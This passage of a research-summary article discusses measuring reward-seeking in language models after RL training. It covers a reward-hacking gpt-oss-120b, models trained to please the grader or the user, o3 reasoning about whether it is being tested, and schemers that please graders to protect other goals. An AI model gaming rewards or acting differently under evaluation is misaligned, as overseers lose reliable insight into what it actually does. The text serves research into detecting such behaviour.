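To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose dispositions they had reason to know. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Its gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The original gpt-oss-120b already had a positive gap, which suggests that such gaps are not unusual, so the change during training is more informative than any single value.

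This is good evidence of the direction of change in one RL run. OpenAI had also found that reasoning about the situation outside the task, such as whether it is a test, increased during capabilities-focused RL in o3 and newer models. The result doesn't show how far the trend would have gone in a longer run, and it may not apply to the public version of o3, which had further training. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that pleases the grader to protect another goal, because both would do what the grader favors.

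The trend is not universal either. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after RL, but the effect did not replicate. This was a project for a training course, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause. Still, the result rules out the prediction that RL with verifiable rewards always makes a model side more with its grader.

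### Varied training

One possible cause is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A limited amount of computing could add to the effect, because adding environments leaves fewer attempts for practicing a skill that is useful in only one of them. Suppose a run has 100,000 attempts. Such a skill gets practice in at most 10,000 of them if there are ten environments, and in about 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets practice in all 100,000 in both cases.

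This predicts the direction of change in reward-seeking, but not the level at which it would settle. The same prediction applies to any strategy that works in many environments, including checking one's work or trying to do what the user asked. Whether reward-seeking beats these strategies depends on how often it conflicts with them. If graders rarely make mistakes, a model that tries to do what the user asked will earn almost as much reward in every environment as one that studies the grader, so varying the environments won't favor one over the other.

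Arguments like this one have so far been mostly qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, could help to test them. It introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on several RL setups and models.

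To test the prediction about variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model with the same number of attempts, some on a few environments and others on many, and measure the grader gap throughout training. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small models in which researchers can set the skill gap themselves and make reward-seeking common enough at the start for RL to act on it. They could then measure how well reward-seeking and direct skills each transfer to environments left out of training. The prediction about variety depends most on its assumption about this transfer.
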